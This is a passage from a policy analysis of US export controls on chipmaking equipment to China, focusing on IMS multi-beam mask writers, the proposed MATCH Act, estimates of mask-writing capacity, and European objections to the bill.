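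This plan gives the allies influence only while China has a supply of good chips to lose. The package before Congress in December 2026 moves away from it by restricting both tools and chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes one bill that would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months. It describes another that would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, which is closer to Khan's monitoring but mainly serves to catch smugglers. The United States still allows some sales of an older Nvidia chip, the H200, so some of the dependence that Khan wanted remains. But a Chinese company that cannot import the best chips has less reason to behave well to keep its supply, and more reason to buy Chinese ones.

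### The MATCH Act

The third bill in the package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, deals with equipment and dates from 2 April. It would make refusal the default for equipment sales to any buyer in China.

Officials would have 60 days after enactment to list the equipment that counts as a chokepoint. The main test is that no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to those of the global market leader's product. The named countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

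The bill also sets a minimum list, which includes all chipmaking equipment that already needs a US licence for a country of concern, and everything in 3B001 unless officials decide that a particular item doesn't belong. Advanced mask writers are in both groups, so officials could not easily remove them from the list. Older mask writers that don't meet the precision thresholds in 3B001 may also be covered, because they already need licences for countries such as Iran.

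The bill names neither IMS nor Austria, but it treats any country outside the "countries of concern" as an allied supplier if it makes covered equipment. That definition includes Austria, which Khan's list of governments omits.

Allied suppliers would have 150 days after enactment to adopt a policy of denial, or controls with the same practical effect. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was making verifiable progress. After that, the United States would have to claim jurisdiction over the equipment itself, restrict the American components inside it, or both.

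That claim would be easy to make for an IMS machine. The bill covers foreign products with any controlled American content, while the present threshold for most sales to China is 25%. It also covers products containing a chip presumably made with American technology, and the part that switches IMS's beamlets is such a chip. The bill would end the exemption for direct shipments from Austria under the current rule on listed Chinese chipmakers.

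The bill exempts existing factories in China whose owners are based elsewhere. It describes these as "fabrication" facilities, so a foreign-owned mask shop in China might not qualify for the exemption. A mask shop that Huawei owns would face the strictest treatment, because the bill covers every facility that Huawei has ever owned or controlled. The act would expire after five years.

By early December 2026 the bill had strong support but was not yet law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add it and two other export control measures to the defence bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support on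 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico).

Faisal wrote that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the three bills. Negotiators had also replaced a ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that companies get US permission. Faisal's account mentions Tokyo Electron and the Dutch scanner maker ASML, but not mask writers, so the final text could treat IMS differently than the April version did.

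### The case for countrywide denial

In April 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published the most detailed argument for this approach, *The Lithography Loophole* by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres. They argue that the allies stopped China from buying EUV scanners but let it buy immersion DUV scanners, which can make nearly equivalent chips at a higher cost. Factories do this by multi-patterning, exposing the same layer several times with different masks to get finer detail than one exposure allows. In 2022, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, sold 7 nm chips made without EUV scanners.

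Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 suitable scanners from ASML in 2024 alone. They want controls based on what a scanner can do, a presumption of denial for all of China, and an end to servicing of capable machines already there. Their report does not mention mask writers or IMS.

Its first recommendation, for capability-based rules, is already partly in place for mask writers, because the 3B001 entry sorts them by technical performance. But the entry measures only precision, and single-beam machines can be precise too. IMS's main advantage is speed on complicated patterns, so a rule meant to single out multi-beam machines would have to measure something like the time needed to write a standard curved pattern at a given dose.

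### Using the supply chain for oversight

Some researchers value a concentrated supply chain as a way to monitor AI development, whoever is doing it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because governments can detect them, count them and keep them from particular users, and because only a few companies can produce the advanced ones.

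Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, drafted a treaty based on the same idea. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance partly by tracking AI chips.

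A treaty of this kind would have to deal with chips that a government made in secret. Mask writers look useful for that because the world needs few of them and each one depends on its manufacturer for parts. Inspectors with access to a mask shop's records could also learn of a new AI chip before a factory printed the first wafer. But a government that kept the masks for an existing AI chip could go on printing it without a mask writer, so inspectors would need to monitor the scanners to estimate how many chips a country was making.

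### How many chips one mask set can print

Huawei's reported target for 2026 gives a sense of scale. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the company wanted 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating in its AI processors. The number of dies of area *A* that fit on a round wafer of diameter *d* is roughly

*n* ≈ π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*)

where the second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. The largest die a standard scanner can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². On a 300 mm wafer this gives about 60 dies. The think tank's report mentions yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process, which would leave 12 working dies per wafer. Huawei's target would then require about 133,000 wafers.

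Each mask has to expose each of those wafers once. The report gives a speed of at least 275 wafers an hour for the type of scanner most Chinese buyers have, so each mask would spend

133,000/275 ≈ 485 hours

in a scanner, or about 20 days. One mask set could in principle print Huawei's entire target for the year. Even with a yield of 5%, each mask would be busy for less than three months.

A real factory would want several copies of each mask, so that it could run scanners in parallel and replace masks that had gathered defects. According to the report, a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and DUV factories must expose a dozen or so layers two to four times. If this comes to 100 masks and the factory wants five copies of each, one multi-beam writer taking five hours per mask would finish all 500 in 104 days. Ten older single-beam writers, at 30 hours per mask, would need 63 days.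 The single-beam estimate is probably too high, because many of the layers are simple.

A country that wants many different chips needs more mask writers. Producing one set of 100 masks for each of a hundred new designs a year would take about six multi-beam writers running continuously, or 34 single-beam ones. Process development requires further capacity because engineers write test masks, study the results and write new ones. Losing access to IMS would therefore do more harm to a chip industry that often tries new designs and processes than to one that makes huge numbers of a few AI processors.

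Mask costs per chip also fall as volume rises. At SemiAnalysis' upper estimate of $50 million for a 3 nm class mask set, the masks would cost about $31 per die spread over Huawei's 1.6 million dies, but $10,000 per chip for a design that sold only 5,000.

### What denial adds while China lacks EUV

China's lack of EUV scanners makes IMS's machines less necessary there, though still useful. The multi-patterning used in place of EUV requires more masks per chip, and the extra masks are for the most demanding layers. A multi-beam writer would produce each mask set sooner and allow more curved shapes, which might improve yields. Refusing to sell one probably slows Chinese chipmakers and somewhat reduces quality, but SMIC's existing production suggests that it doesn't stop them from making 7 nm chips.

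A Chinese EUV scanner would make mask writing a more serious obstacle. The journalist Fanny Potkin reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers were testing a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. If they succeed, Chinese chip factories will need EUV masks, which are the hardest to write without a multi-beam machine.

Slow mask writing alone would not stop a state-backed programme. IMS staff estimate that multi-beam machines write 2 nm EUV masks more than ten times as fast as single-beam machines, so a mask that takes an IMS machine five hours might take a single-beam machine 50 hours or somewhat more. Two dozen such masks would occupy one single-beam machine for about 50 days, a delay the programme could accept. Quality is likely to be the harder problem, because a pattern with too many errors is useless no matter how long the programme is willing to wait.

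The strongest argument for denying China IMS's machines now is preventive. Mask writers matter most once China has EUV, but a machine sold today for DUV masks could write EUV masks later. If governments wait until China has a working EUV scanner, its mask shops may already have bought the mask writers they need.

Denying new sales also leaves installed machines running. The MATCH Act is meant to reach them through a broad definition of servicing that includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training. This would probably affect multi-beam writers sooner than single-beam ones, because multi-beam writers contain a switching assembly that single-beam writers lack. The assembly wears out within a few years, and a mask shop without a replacement would lose the use of the machine. However, a mask shop could stock up on spares during the 150 days of diplomacy. The American Enterprise Institute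 blames an earlier delay in Dutch controls for giving Chinese chipmakers two years to stockpile other equipment.

### Would controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*. ASML has a commercial reason to say this, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. The mechanism is still plausible, because a Chinese factory that can buy the world's best machine has little reason to buy a worse domestic one, and a domestic toolmaker needs customers to improve.

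China was already trying to become self-sufficient before the strictest controls, although equipment was not its priority. Khan reported that chip factories received 65% of an initial $12.7 billion in subsidies, while equipment and materials together received 8%. Controls have probably shifted that balance. China would probably struggle to develop its own multi-beam mask writers soon enough to make a control on them pointless, since even NuFlare needed years to follow IMS.

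China has skill in electron-beam writing. In August 2025, Chinese media reported that a team at Zhejiang University had built Xizhi, a machine that can draw lines 8 nm wide and position them to within 0.6 nm. It writes directly onto wafers for research and small batches. That resolution is finer than mask making needs, but a mask writer must also stay accurate across a whole plate and finish in a reasonable time.

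The patterned area of a full-size mask is four times the scanner's field in each direction, or about 137 square centimetres. By the dose formula, exposing half of it at 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre takes about 6.9 millicoulombs of charge. A single fine beam carrying one nanoampere, a reasonable current for a research machine, would take 80 days to deliver that charge. Ten times the current would cut the time to eight days but blur the beam. Xizhi is evidence that China can train the right engineers and build good electron optics, but it does not put China close to replacing IMS.

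The MATCH Act's main test is what China can produce on the date of enactment, so a competitive Chinese mask writer that appeared in 2029 would not by itself remove mask writers from the American control list. Allied companies could then lose sales to a Chinese rival for no security benefit until the act expired.

### Who pays, and who might refuse

European governments object mainly to the way the United States would impose the controls. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to *Roundup* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The controls would also put up to $9 billion of the Dutch company ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

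Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage under existing European controls. Supporters of the bill can accept his point about leakage and still disagree with him. The American Enterprise Institute's main complaint, for example, is about scanners that ASML sold to China legally.

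Xinhua did not list Austria among the governments that spoke up. Austria has much less money at stake, since IMS's profits are small. Intel, IMS's largest owner, and TSMC, another shareholder, compete with Chinese chipmakers, so they may not mind if those companies wait longer for masks. A ban on mask writers could therefore be one of the cheaper parts of the MATCH Act for Europe. Austria might still refuse on principle, or follow a common EU position that the Dutch had shaped around ASML's interests.

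Fedasiuk and Torres concede that American jurisdiction over allied machines would cause deep friction and should be a last resort. The bill first allows 150 days for diplomacy, but that is very little time for a government to change its licensing policy, and the threat of American jurisdiction afterwards makes the negotiation less friendly from the start. An agreement among Austria, Japan and the United States that covered only mask writers might be easier to reach, because it would leave out the dispute over ASML.

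### The allies' own dependence on IMS

Mask writers are attractive as a chokepoint because their supply is concentrated, but this also leaves the countries that use them vulnerable to disruption. A fire at IMS's factory or a shortage of one component could delay new machines for all the leading chipmakers at once. China could also respond to a ban by withholding something that IMS or its suppliers need. Fedasiuk and Torres think China is likely to retaliate against stricter equipment controls.

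As with a ban on China, the effects would reach new designs before existing production. This could hurt the allies more than China, because their chip industry introduces far more advanced designs and relies on multi-beam writers to do so.

NuFlare's multi-beam machine reduces this danger, and chipmakers have good reason to help it succeed even if IMS's machines are better. A second supplier in Japan would not weaken a joint control much, because any serious agreement on mask writers would have to include Japan anyway. A new supplier in a country outside the agreement would make the allies' supply more secure but give China another place to buy.
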